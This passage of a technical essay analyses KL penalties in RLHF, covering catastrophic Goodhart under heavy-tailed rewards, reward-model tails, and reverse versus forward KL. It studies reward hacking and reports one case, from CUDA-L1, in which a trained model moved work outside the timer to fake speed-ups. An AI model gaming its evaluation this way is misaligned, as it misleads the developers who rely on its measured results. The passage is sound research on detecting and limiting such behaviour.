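A change that no reader would care about can also produce a large KL. Suppose that in a long answer the reference reaches 50 positions where it is equally likely to write "big" or "large", and the choice has no effect on the rest of the text. A policy that always writes "large" but otherwise matches the reference adds $\log 2\approx0.69$ nats at each position, which by the chain rule gives a total of about 35 nats. With the same KL, a policy could instead always produce an event that the reference produces once in $2^{50}$ responses, or roughly once in a quadrillion.

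Real models come close to this. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) describes an experiment on mathematics problems in which the model had to start its answer with each of its 20 most probable first tokens in turn. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma4-31B, an open model, puts nearly all its probability on a single first token. Even so, the share of correct answers was nearly the same whichever of the 20 it started with. If one of these alternatives has a probability of one in 10,000, a policy that always starts with it is at least 9.2 nats from the reference and solves about as many problems. (The first token mattered more for the base version of the model, whose accuracy fell from 70% with its most probable first token to 55% with its twentieth.)

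A large change in behaviour can produce a small KL, and a trivial change a large one, because KL depends on the probabilities of responses and not on what they mean or do. Suppose the reference is equally likely to write "colour" or "color" in reply to one question, and equally likely to write "take 5 mg" or "take 50 mg" in reply to another. Always choosing the same spelling gives a KL of 0.69 nats on the first question, and always choosing the same dose gives the same KL on the second, even if that dose is wrong. More generally, swapping the probabilities of any two responses in both distributions leaves KL unchanged, however different their consequences.

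If we group responses by meaning, as the derivation above groups them by event, the total KL is the KL between the two models' distributions over meanings plus the average KL between their ways of wording each meaning. In the headache example, all of the KL can come from the first part, while in the example of "big" and "large" it all comes from the second. A training log gives only the sum. Separating the parts requires deciding which responses mean the same thing, and distances that count synonyms as close already include such a decision.

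A policy's total KL from the reference is an upper limit on the KL between their distributions over meanings. If the total is 0.1 nats, the KL over meanings is at most 0.1 nats, however outputs are grouped by meaning. But a large total KL isn't evidence of a large change in meaning.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested whether KL could be used to detect behavioural differences between two models. It took responses that one of the models had written to prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. It scored each token position by the KL between the models' predictions, together with how uncertain each model was, and examined how the responses continued from the highest-scoring positions. The method found places where the models wrote different things, but these differences were mostly low-level, and it didn't find the more interesting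 differences in behaviour. The test was small and approximated KL from the 20 most probable tokens, and a better scoring rule might work better.

KL can also misrank policies by how much they over-optimise a flawed reward. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares KL penalties of several strengths with a method that directly models which responses the proxy reward can score reliably. The KL-penalised policies over-optimised the proxy, while policies trained with the other method did not, even though their KL was larger. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the responses within a given KL of the reference and those the reward model scores accurately. A KL limit tight enough to exclude the responses it scores unreliably also excludes many that would be safe.

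### A few tokens can decide the result

After training, researchers can look for the positions where the policy and the reference differ. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, did this for models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, with an automatic check of the answer as the reward. They mainly compared Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model, with two versions of it, one trained with DAPO and the other with SimpleRL. DAPO is a training recipe that has no KL penalty and allows relatively large increases in a token's probability at each update. SimpleRL is a more restrictive recipe.

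They had each RL model write 32 answers to every problem in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students. At every token, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the RL model's next-token prediction with the base model's. This divergence averages the KL of each prediction from an equal mixture of the two. It is symmetric, and because it never exceeds $\log 2$, a few extreme positions can't dominate the results.

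The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed a much larger share of positions. Most of the measurements covered only the most probable tokens, the ones a model would sample under the settings used, but the pattern held when the researchers estimated the full distributions. On average, the divergence was highest near the beginning of an answer and rose slightly again near the end, though individual answers varied widely.

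Even where the predictions differed substantially, RL had mostly raised the probability of tokens that were already plausible under the base model. At these positions, the RL model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's first choices had a probability below 1% under the base model.

To test whether these few positions mattered, Meng and colleagues swapped tokens between the models. The base model wrote an answer, but the RL model chose the next token wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. In a second experiment, the RL model wrote the answer and the base model chose the tokens at such positions. They repeated both experiments on the 2025 competition. The token counts below exclude swaps in which both models chose the same token.

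| Competition and RL recipe | Base model's accuracy, before and after receiving RL tokens | RL model's accuracy, before and after receiving base tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, SimpleRL | 8% → over 25% (38 tokens per answer) | 26% → under 8.3% (29 tokens) |
| 2024, DAPO | 8% → over 44% (280 tokens) | 45% → under 8.5% (173 tokens) |
| 2025, SimpleRL | 5% → over 14% (13 tokens) | 13% → under 4% (31 tokens) |
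| 2025, DAPO | 5% → over 33% (230 tokens) | 32% → under 4.5% (181 tokens) |

Swapping between 1.5% and about 10% of the tokens in an answer was enough to produce or remove the whole benefit of training. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps increased, so the benefit came from many small decisions rather than one crucial token. The base model relied heavily on the RL model, whose predictions determined both where to intervene and what to write.

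These results explain how behaviour can change a lot while KL per token stays low. They don't establish that the total KL was low, and Jensen–Shannon values can't be converted into a total KL. As a rough illustration, making a token certain when the base model gave it a 20% chance adds 1.6 nats. If each of the 38 swaps in the first row added that much, the total would be about 61 nats, or only 0.06 nats per token in an answer of roughly a thousand tokens.

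The experiment also shows that replacing a word with a synonym can affect accuracy. Many of the base model's substitutes looked as sensible as the tokens they replaced, and some pairs were interchangeable to a human reader. Accuracy still fell, because a language model conditions everything it writes next on the exact words so far. The example of "big" and "large" assumed that the choice had no effect on the rest of the text. That assumption can fail in a long chain of reasoning, so one has to check the answers before dismissing a change of wording as trivial.

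Changes from safety training can also be concentrated in a few tokens. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared safety-trained and base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on a fixed set of harmful answers, and found that the KL between them was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) reports a similar decline for a model trained directly on preference pairs. In *SAVeR²* (2026), however, reasoning-based safety training produced a KL that stayed high throughout responses to safety prompts and low on responses to general prompts.

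### What a KL budget does rule out

Defenders of the KL penalty can fairly reply that its purpose is to prevent disasters, not to detect every change, and that a disaster is usually something the reference model almost never does. Before discussing the penalty's weaknesses, Cohen and colleagues argue that if a very bad outcome is unlikely under the reference, a KL limit keeps it very unlikely under the policy.

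The event price turns this into a bound. The quantity $a\log a+(1-a)\log(1-a)$ is never below $-\log 2$, and dropping the small positive term $(1-a)\log\frac{1}{1-p}$ only lowers the price. A policy with a KL of at most $K$ therefore satisfies

$$a\le\frac{K+\log 2}{\log(1/p)}.$$

Gerchinovitz and colleagues prove a version of this bound in which $a$, $p$ and $K$ are averages over prompts, and the event can differ from one prompt to the next. The penalty used in training also averages KL over prompts, so even this diluted figure limits the overall rate of harm on the training prompts, although it only weakly limits the rate on any single prompt.

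Solving for $a$ without the simplification gives a tighter limit. The table shows the highest probability that an event can reach.

| Probability under the reference | Budget of 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 36% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.7% | 5.9% | 52% |

A small KL limit does protect against very rare behaviours. If the limit is 1 nat for the whole response, no training process, however bad its reward, can make a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference happen more than about a tenth of the time. Elaborate behaviours are even harder to reach. A plan that needs 20 separate choices, each with a 10% chance under the reference given the ones before, requires 46 nats to carry out reliably. The objection that large changes in behaviour can need little KL is therefore weakest for very rare harms under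 a small total limit.

The KL budget should depend on how serious the harm is. A rate of 1.2%, up 12,000-fold from one in a million, may be tolerable for rudeness but not for instructions that could kill someone. Guaranteeing that such an event stays below one in a thousand requires a budget of about 0.006 nats for the entire response. Bai and colleagues' policies typically stayed below 100 nats, but a limit that loose guarantees nothing under this bound. Making the harm rarer under the reference helps only slowly because the bound depends on the logarithm of $p$, as the last two rows of the table show.

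These are worst cases, in which the policy uses all of its allowed KL divergence to change the probability of one event. Training has no tendency to produce such a policy unless the reward favours the event or something correlated with it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* therefore calls KL regularisation "a last-resort hedge", which limits the damage from a faulty proxy reward without correcting the reward itself.

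Using the bound also requires a value for $p$, which developers can't easily obtain. Observing a one-in-a-million behaviour even once takes about a million samples from the reference, on the right prompts. Even if the careful people whom the reference imitates would never behave that way, the reference can still give the behaviour a noticeable probability. In an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, an RL agent penalised for its KL from the language model Mixtral learned to exploit this kind of difference between a reference and the people it imitates.

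## Can a policy exploit a flawed reward while staying near the reference?

A small KL limit keeps a policy from producing the reference model's rare responses much more often, but those responses can still dominate the average proxy reward if their scores are high enough. Suppose a faulty reward model scores most responses near 2 and a few strange ones in the millions. A policy that writes a strange response once in 100,000 attempts can behave almost exactly like the reference, yet its average proxy reward can be many times higher.

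Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out when a policy can exploit a flawed reward while staying near the reference. They write the proxy reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true utility of a response and $X$ is the reward model's error. Whether a policy can raise $U$ with almost no KL divergence from the reference depends on how quickly high values of $U$ become rare under the reference.

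### Heavy and light tails

Let $\bar F(t)$ be the probability that a response from the reference scores above $t$. The distribution of scores is heavy-tailed if $e^{\lambda t}\bar F(t)\to\infty$ for every $\lambda>0$, which means that $\bar F(t)$ falls more slowly than any decaying exponential. It is light-tailed if some decaying exponential eventually stays above $\bar F(t)$. Normal distributions, exponential distributions and any distribution with a maximum are light-tailed. Lognormal distributions and power laws are heavy-tailed.

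Theorem 1 applies to any heavy-tailed distribution $Q$ with a finite mean. For any target mean and any positive KL limit, some distribution $P$ has a mean above the target and KL($P$ ‖ $Q$) below the limit.

The proof constructs $P$. Pick a high threshold $t$, raise the total probability of scores above it to $c/t$, and scale down everything else to compensate. The added probability sits at scores above $t$, so it raises the mean by at least about $c$. By the event-price formula, with some small terms dropped,

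$$\mathrm{KL}\lesssim\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}.$$

For a heavy-tailed distribution, $\log(1/\bar F(t))$ grows more slowly than $t$. Raising the threshold $t$ therefore drives the KL towards zero while the gain stays at $c$ or more, however large $c$ is.

Take a Pareto distribution, a power law, with $\bar F(t)=t^{-2}$ for $t\ge1$. Its mean is 2, and scores above $t$ average $2t$. Under the reference, a score above $t=10^6$ has probability $10^{-12}$. Raising that to $10^{-5}$ contributes $10^{-5}\ln 10^7\approx1.6\times10^{-4}$ nats, and scaling down the rest subtracts $10^{-5}$, which leaves about $1.5\times10^{-4}$. The scores involved average two million, so the mean rises by 20. Other thresholds give the same gain at very different prices:

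| Threshold | Reference's chance of exceeding it | Policy's chance | KL, nats | Gain in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^2$ | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-1}$ | 0.60 | 20 |
| $10^4$ | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-3}$ | 0.011 | 20 |
| $10^6$ | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-5}$ | 0.00015 | 20 |
| $10^8$ | $10^{-16}$ | $10^{-7}$ | 0.000002 | 20 |

Light tails rule this out. Theorem 2 states that if the reference distribution is light-tailed, a limit on KL also limits the mean, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the KL does. One can see why from the inequality behind the $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ bound for normal rewards. With a KL of $K$ and a reference mean of $\mu$, the gain is at most

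$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(K+\log\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{\lambda(U-\mu)}\big]\Big)$$

for any $\lambda>0$. With a light tail, the expectation is finite for small enough $\lambda$. With a heavy tail it is infinite for every $\lambda$, and the bound is useless. To gain 20 from an exponential distribution with mean 1, a policy needs at least 17 nats. From a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, it needs 200.

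Increasing the penalty coefficient $\beta$ does not help when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed. If a policy can gain any amount of reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference, then reward minus $\beta$ times KL has no upper limit for any $\beta$. The normalising sum $Z(x)$ in the formula for the optimal policy is infinite, so no optimal policy exists.

No real language model strictly meets this condition, because a limited response length allows only finitely many responses, so the reward has a maximum. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its actual range. In the Pareto example, cutting off all scores above $10^8$ would reduce the gain at the $10^6$ threshold only from 20 to 19.8.

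### From scores to language-model policies

A policy affects scores only through the tokens it generates. Theorem 3 extends the construction to language models by using the facts that adding a token to a text has only one possible result and that the reward depends only on the finished text.

The construction multiplies the reference's probability of each response by one factor if the response's reward is above $t$ and by another if it isn't. Responses with the same reward keep their relative odds, so the KL over responses is no larger than the KL over scores. The probability of each next token is the share of the reweighted responses beginning with the text so far that continue with that token. A language model with these next-token probabilities produces exactly the reweighted distribution.

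Corollary 1 combines the theorems for the case where true utility is light-tailed but errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed. In this case, there are policies whose KL divergence from the reference approaches zero and whose proxy reward grows without limit, while their average utility approaches a value no higher than the reference's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

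"Catastrophic" here means that all benefit from optimisation is lost, not necessarily that harm is done. With the $10^6$ threshold, the policy produces an extreme response once in 100,000 attempts and otherwise behaves like the reference, so most users would notice nothing. A developer would see average reward rise from 2 to 22 at a negligible KL and might conclude that training had gone very well. The low KL correctly indicates that behaviour has hardly changed, but it would be a mistake to treat a high reward at a low KL as evidence of improvement. Average utility would fall much only if the rare responses were extremely harmful.

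Kwa and colleagues suspect that a policy's utility would also stay near the reference's when developers hold KL at a fixed positive value. They describe a toy policy that can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme those exploits are. Improving quality uses up some of the allowed KL. Once exploits bring in very large rewards, the policy gets more reward by giving up quality and using that KL for further exploitation. The argument is informal, and they don't prove that training would produce such a policy.

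### When errors don't matter, and when they do

Light-tailed errors can be fairly harmless. Under Theorem 4, if utility $V$ and error $X$ are independent and light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average utility grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero. Since $e^{U/\beta}=e^{V/\beta}e^{X/\beta}$, the exponential tilt changes the distributions of $V$ and $X$ separately, so utility has the same distribution as it would if the reward contained no error.

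The policy still spends some KL on raising $X$. If $V$ and $X$ are normal with equal variances, it gains about 71% of the utility that a perfect reward would have given at the same KL. (This argument requires $Z(x)$ to be finite for every $\beta$, so the tails must fall faster than every exponential, as those of the normal distribution do. The exponential distribution itself is light-tailed but doesn't qualify.)

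Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues write that it seems to fail in practice. Gold-reward curves that rise and then fall are one reason to doubt it, because light-tailed, independent errors wouldn't produce them. Kwa and colleagues suggest that policies optimised for high error may activate features that the reward model scores highly and people dislike.

Optimising a proxy reward can keep raising utility even when utility and error are dependent. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) studied the case where the two are jointly normal and may be correlated. They model optimisation as selecting responses whose proxy reward exceeds a rising threshold. If utility has a larger variance than the error, the average utility of the selected responses keeps rising, even though the correlation between utility and proxy reward among those responses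 falls to zero.

The KL-penalised optimum behaves similarly. If $U$ and $V$ are jointly normal under the reference, its gain in utility is their covariance divided by $\beta$, so utility keeps rising as $\beta$ falls, as long as the proxy and utility are positively correlated under the reference. Utility can peak and then fall only if score and utility are related differently among high-scoring responses than among other responses.

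Kwa and colleagues give an example in which optimisation fails even though the reward model's error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility. Utility is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model is exact except when utility is between −1 and 1, where it adds normal noise with standard deviation 2. Very high scores then come almost entirely from responses in that range, so selecting for even higher scores can't raise average utility above 1. An unbiased reward model with light-tailed errors can therefore fail if it is least reliable about ordinary responses.

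Heavy-tailed error can do more damage when it depends on utility. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the largest errors tend to fall on the worst responses, and selection drives utility to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had already distinguished a weak law, under which over-optimising is useless for the true goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful.

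In Theorems 5 and 6, Kwa and colleagues analyse accepting only responses whose reward exceeds a threshold, assuming that error is independent of utility. As the threshold rises, average utility returns to the reference's level if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than utility's. If the error's tail is light enough and utility has no upper limit, average utility grows without limit. The problem with heavy tails is therefore not specific to KL. But a high threshold takes the policy far from the reference. Accepting only the top one in a million responses, for example, gives a KL of 13.8 nats. A policy with a tiny KL would write the worst responses too rarely to lower average utility much, unless they were extraordinarily bad.

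### Are the tails of real reward models heavy?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model based on Pythia and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. With Starling, they also scored 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens that Llama 7B-chat had generated. This second test is closer to the theory, which depends on the tail of the distribution under the reference model.

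The Pythia model's scores on random tokens looked approximately normal, and so did Starling's scores on Llama's text. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous because their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's and one outlier could have been a sign of a heavy tail.

The researchers also used the Hill estimator, which averages the logarithms of the ratios of the highest scores to a cut-off. For a power-law tail, the estimate settles near a constant as the cut-off changes, and in the Pareto example that constant would be 0.5. On Llama's text the estimate didn't settle, so it gave no evidence of a heavy tail. On random tokens it was about 0.20 for the higher scores but fluctuated, which the researchers considered consistent with a light tail. The check is less informative about other heavy tails, such as the lognormal's, because the estimate doesn't settle for those either.

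Random samples seldom include the most extreme responses, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring sequences with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that repeatedly substitutes tokens to raise the score. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of −0.33 for Llama's own text. Its log-probability under Llama was −1,339.7. A policy that wrote this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise matched Llama would have a KL of

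$$0.01\times(\ln 0.01+1339.7)\approx13.35\text{ nats}$$

and would gain only about 0.026 in average reward. Selecting Llama's highest-scoring responses would gain far more for the same KL.

This calculation also shows how much KL divergence a policy needs to gain reward from a rare response. Each unit of extra reward requires roughly the response's improbability under the reference, in nats, divided by the reward it adds. That is about 520 nats per unit for the sequence they found, but less than 0.00001 in the Pareto example at the $10^6$ threshold. A response can receive a very high score and still be a poor exploit under a KL penalty if the reference would almost never generate it.

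Kwa and colleagues conclude that the reward models are probably light-tailed, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that their errors are too. They couldn't search all of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. Both reward models are old, and later attacks have found much larger errors. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found nonsense that a top-ranked reward model scored at 33.6 to 43.8 on average, depending on the attack, compared with 17.5 for answers by GPT-5. Random tokens averaged −3.4, so random sampling would have missed the problem. But their search used no KL penalty, so it doesn't establish that a policy near an ordinary reference could exploit these errors.

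Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. To make the tails heavier, they took the rewards from a small reward model and raised the size of each to the power 6, 8 or 10, keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses but exaggerates the extremes. At the eighth power, a reward of 2 becomes 256 and a reward of 3 becomes 6,561. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on these rewards, and used a stronger reward model, unused in training, as a proxy for the true reward.

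The stronger model's score, when trained with a KL penalty on the altered rewards, rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference. Runs with a different divergence were much more stable. This supports the concern about KL and extreme rewards, but the collapse came after the policy had moved some distance, whereas Theorem 3 concerns policies whose KL is almost zero. The transformation also shrinks rewards between −1 and 1, so it weakens the signal about ordinary responses as well as making extreme rewards larger.

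### Would training find such a policy?

The theorems prove that low-KL exploits exist under certain conditions. Kwa and colleagues note that training may not reach them, because the outcome depends on the dynamics of reinforcement learning. They think it more likely that reward and KL both grow.

In the Pareto example, the exploits that require the least KL divergence are also the hardest to discover. About 15 of 150,000 responses from the reference would be expected to score above 100, but the chance of even one scoring above $10^6$ is less than one in a million. Training could readily learn the exploit that requires 0.60 nats but would probably never encounter the one that requires 0.00015. This protection is weaker if moderately high-scoring responses resemble the extreme ones, because the policy can then reach the extreme ones gradually instead of finding one by chance.

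The method of optimisation also matters. Best-of-$n$ sampling can't multiply any response's probability by more than $n$, while the $10^6$ exploit multiplies some probabilities by ten million. Best-of-$n$ needs $n\approx154$ and a KL of about 4 nats to gain 20 from the same Pareto distribution. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that the gain from best-of-$n$ grows no faster than a power of $\log n$ for a class of heavy-tailed rewards with tails somewhat lighter than a power law's.

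Some training algorithms also ignore how extreme an outlier reward is. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which is widely used for language models, samples a group of responses to each prompt and rescales each reward by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If seven of eight responses have a reward of 0, the eighth's rescaled reward is about 2.65 whether its original reward was 10 or a million. This removes the incentive to seek ever larger rewards within such a group. But if the other seven responses differ slightly in quality, a large outlier makes their rescaled rewards almost equal, and the policy learns little about which of them are better.

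### Rewards without a natural maximum

Reward can also come from a program that measures the outcome rather than from a learned reward model, and the program's score may have no obvious upper limit. For example, some developers train models to write GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, and reward them for speed. Halving a kernel's running time doubles its speed-up, so a measurement error that makes the time look close to zero produces an enormous reward.

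*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on this kind of reward. Across 250 tasks, the model's final kernels had a median speed-up of 1.42×, a mean of 3.12× and a maximum of 120×. This distribution has a long upper tail, but it combines different tasks, so it doesn't show that rewards for any one prompt are heavy-tailed.

In an early version, 82 of the 250 kernels moved work to where the timer didn't measure it, which produced a false 18-fold overall speed-up. The training objective included a KL penalty, but the researchers still had to correct the timer and add other checks. They also standardised the rewards and clipped them at 1.5 so that no single solution could dominate training.

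Others limit the reward from the start. In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a reward based on raw speed-up was prone to outliers and favoured easy kernels. They replaced it with four fixed values: −1 for an incorrect kernel, and 1, 2 or 3 for a correct one, depending on which standard implementations it clearly beat. The share of tasks on which the model beat the standard compiler rose from 60.4% to 96.8%. The change also removed differences in scale between tasks, so removing outliers may not explain the whole improvement. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) caps its performance reward at a fourfold speed-up, partly to limit the effect of timing errors.

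For learned reward models, *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) subtracts the reward of a reference response and passes the difference through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that stays between 0 and 1. Capping rewards in any such way rules out the unlimited gains in Theorem 1. If rewards lie in an interval of width $B$, a standard inequality bounds the gain in average reward by $B\sqrt{K/2}$ at a KL of $K$. With $B=1$ and a KL of 0.01 nats, the gain is at most about 0.07. With $B$ in the millions, the bound is too loose to be useful, so the cap has to be close to the range of ordinary rewards.

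The bound also has to apply to each response's reward. Kwa and colleagues consider a developer who instead applies a sigmoid to the average reward. If rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can still raise the average enormously with almost no KL divergence. Once the sigmoid is near its maximum, raising the average further adds almost nothing to the objective. The best way left to improve it is to reduce KL divergence, which returns utility to the reference's level.

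Limiting rewards can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose true reward is profit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and an agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

A bounded reward can still be wrong. If an automatic checker accepts a false answer that the reference writes 1% of the time, a policy can give that answer every time at the same low KL as the painkiller recommendation.

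## Does the direction of the divergence decide which behaviours survive?

If the reference gives an answer in 1% of responses and the policy gives it every time, the reverse KL is 4.6 nats, all of it due to removing the other 99% of responses. Removing a smaller share can produce a much lower reverse KL. If the reference refuses a certain request 10% of the time and the policy never does, then, as with the model that stopped asking clarifying questions, reverse KL can be as low as 0.105 nats while forward KL is infinite.

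Textbooks call reverse KL "mode-seeking" because it allows a distribution to concentrate on some clusters of responses and drop others. They call forward KL "mass-covering" because it requires a distribution to put some probability wherever the reference does.

### What each direction makes cheap

Reverse KL when the policy drops a behaviour has the same formula as forward KL when the policy adds one. If the policy drops a behaviour that makes up a share $m$ of the reference's responses and rescales the rest, every remaining response becomes $1/(1-m)$ times as probable, so reverse KL is $-\log(1-m)$. If the policy instead gives a share $u$ of its responses to a behaviour the reference never shows, every other response becomes $1-u$ times as probable, so forward KL is $-\log(1-u)$.

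| Change from the reference to the policy | Reverse KL, nats | Forward KL, nats |
|---|---|---|
| A behaviour in 10% of responses disappears | 0.105 | infinite |
| The same behaviour falls to one response in a million | 0.105 | 1.06 |
| Half of all responses show a behaviour the reference never shows | infinite | 0.69 |
| Half of all responses show a behaviour the reference shows once in a billion | 9.7 | 0.69 |

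The infinite values matter less than they seem to, because a language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability. Users would regard a refusal that appears once in a million responses as gone, yet the forward KL for that change is 1.06 nats, which is ten times the reverse KL but hardly enough to prevent the change.

A small limit on reverse KL therefore lets a policy lose behaviours that the reference shows only some of the time, such as refusals, caveats or clarifying questions. The limit protects common behaviours better. On a prompt that the reference refuses 99% of the time, removing the refusals adds 4.6 nats to the divergence.

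A small limit on forward KL lets a policy gain new behaviours. With a limit of $K$ nats, a behaviour that the reference practically never shows can reach a probability of $1-e^{-K}$, which is 9.5% at 0.1 nats and 63% at 1 nat. Under reverse KL, the corresponding figures are 0.7% and 5.9% for an event with a one-in-a-billion chance under the reference. These fall further as the event becomes rarer, but the forward KL figures stay the same. A developer has good reason to prefer reverse KL if they mainly fear unprecedented behaviour, and some reason to prefer forward KL if they fear losing an occasional safeguard.

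Reverse KL also penalises useful new behaviour. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) shows this with a reference learned from demonstrations. The researchers fixed the reference's average action at one that achieved 60% of the best possible performance, then narrowed the spread of actions around it. As the spread approached zero, the KL term and the gradients exploded, training became unstable and performance suffered. The KL term grows this way because two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means one unit apart have a KL of $1/(2\sigma^2)$, which is 0.5 nats for $\sigma=1$ and 5,000 nats for $\sigma=0.01$. An overconfident reference therefore leads to a large penalty for every departure, including those that correct its mistakes.

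### Fitting a distribution and maximising a reward

The textbook terms come from a different problem, approximating a complicated distribution with a simpler one. If the target has two equal, well-separated peaks and the approximation can have only one, reverse KL is lowest, at about 0.69 nats, when the approximation covers a single peak, because spreading over both would put probability in the gap where the target has almost none. Forward KL is lowest when the approximation spreads over both peaks, because missing one adds so much to the divergence.

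In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that this intuition doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They give two reasons. First, a flexible model can match a target with many peaks, so fully minimising either KL leads to the same distribution. Second, the penalised objective has a target other than the reference. With a reverse KL penalty, that target is the exponentially tilted reference, $\pi^*$. If $\pi^*$ has lost most of the reference's behaviours, a policy that fits it perfectly will have lost them too.

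What survives then depends on the shape of the optimum. For reverse KL the optimum is the tilt, proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$. For forward KL, the policy appears in the penalty only through $\beta\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\log\pi(y)$. Take the derivative of the objective with respect to each response's probability, and set it equal to a constant $\lambda$, which enforces the rule that probabilities sum to one:

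$$R(y)+\beta\,\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}=\lambda\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-R(y)}.$$

Here $\lambda$ must exceed the highest reward. It has no simple closed form, but a computer can find it by trying values until the probabilities sum to one.

The tilt multiplies the reference's odds between two responses by $e^{(R_1-R_2)/\beta}$. The forward optimum multiplies them by a different factor:

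$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\cdot\frac{\lambda-R_2}{\lambda-R_1}.$$

If $R_1=R_2$, both factors are 1, so forward KL also keeps the ratio of the two answers' probabilities the same as in the reference, for any $\beta$. This applies whenever an automatic checker gives every correct answer a reward of 1. If the reference writes one correct proof 15 times as often as another, the optimal policy does too, even under forward KL, which is supposedly mass-covering.

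With unequal rewards, a small gap can be decisive. A difference of 0.1 at $\beta=0.01$ multiplies the odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, under reverse KL. At $\beta=0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the multiplier is above $10^{43}$. If a reward model slightly prefers one of two good answers, the other one practically vanishes. (When labellers disagree, the same arithmetic can erase a minority's preferences, a problem known as preference collapse.)

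Forward KL shifts the odds much less. When two answers are equally likely under the reference, the same reward gap of 0.1 makes the better one about 20 times as likely as the other at $\beta=0.01$ and about 200 times as likely at $\beta=0.001$. The better answer still gets most of the probability (95% in the first case), but the other remains easy to find by sampling.

### How much of a refusal is left

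Suppose the reward model gives 1 for complying with the earlier request, which the reference refuses 10% of the time, and 0 for refusing it. With $\beta=0.01$, the reverse KL optimum refuses with a probability of about $4\times10^{-45}$, while the forward KL optimum refuses about once in a thousand responses. In general, if the highest reward is 1 and the lowest is 0, the forward optimum gives every response at least $\beta/(1+\beta)$ times its reference probability, because $\lambda$ never exceeds the highest reward by more than $\beta$. Forward KL does preserve the behaviour in a sense, but refusing once in a thousand responses offers little protection.

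These figures also resolve an apparent disagreement over whether a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, the loss of all but one or a few clusters of responses. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that it does, in the sense that the optimal policy can't be deterministic. That policy is an exponential tilt of the reference, so it gives every action some probability if the reference does. The proof is correct, but it only requires probabilities above zero, and they can be as small as $4\times10^{-45}$. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure to collapse to the reward term, which favours the highest-reward outcome without limit. A KL penalty only opposes that pressure and needs careful tuning. The paper proposes dividing the reward for an outcome by the policy's probability of producing it. Outcomes then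 tend towards probabilities proportional to their rewards, and the KL penalty is needed only to control how close the policy stays to the reference.

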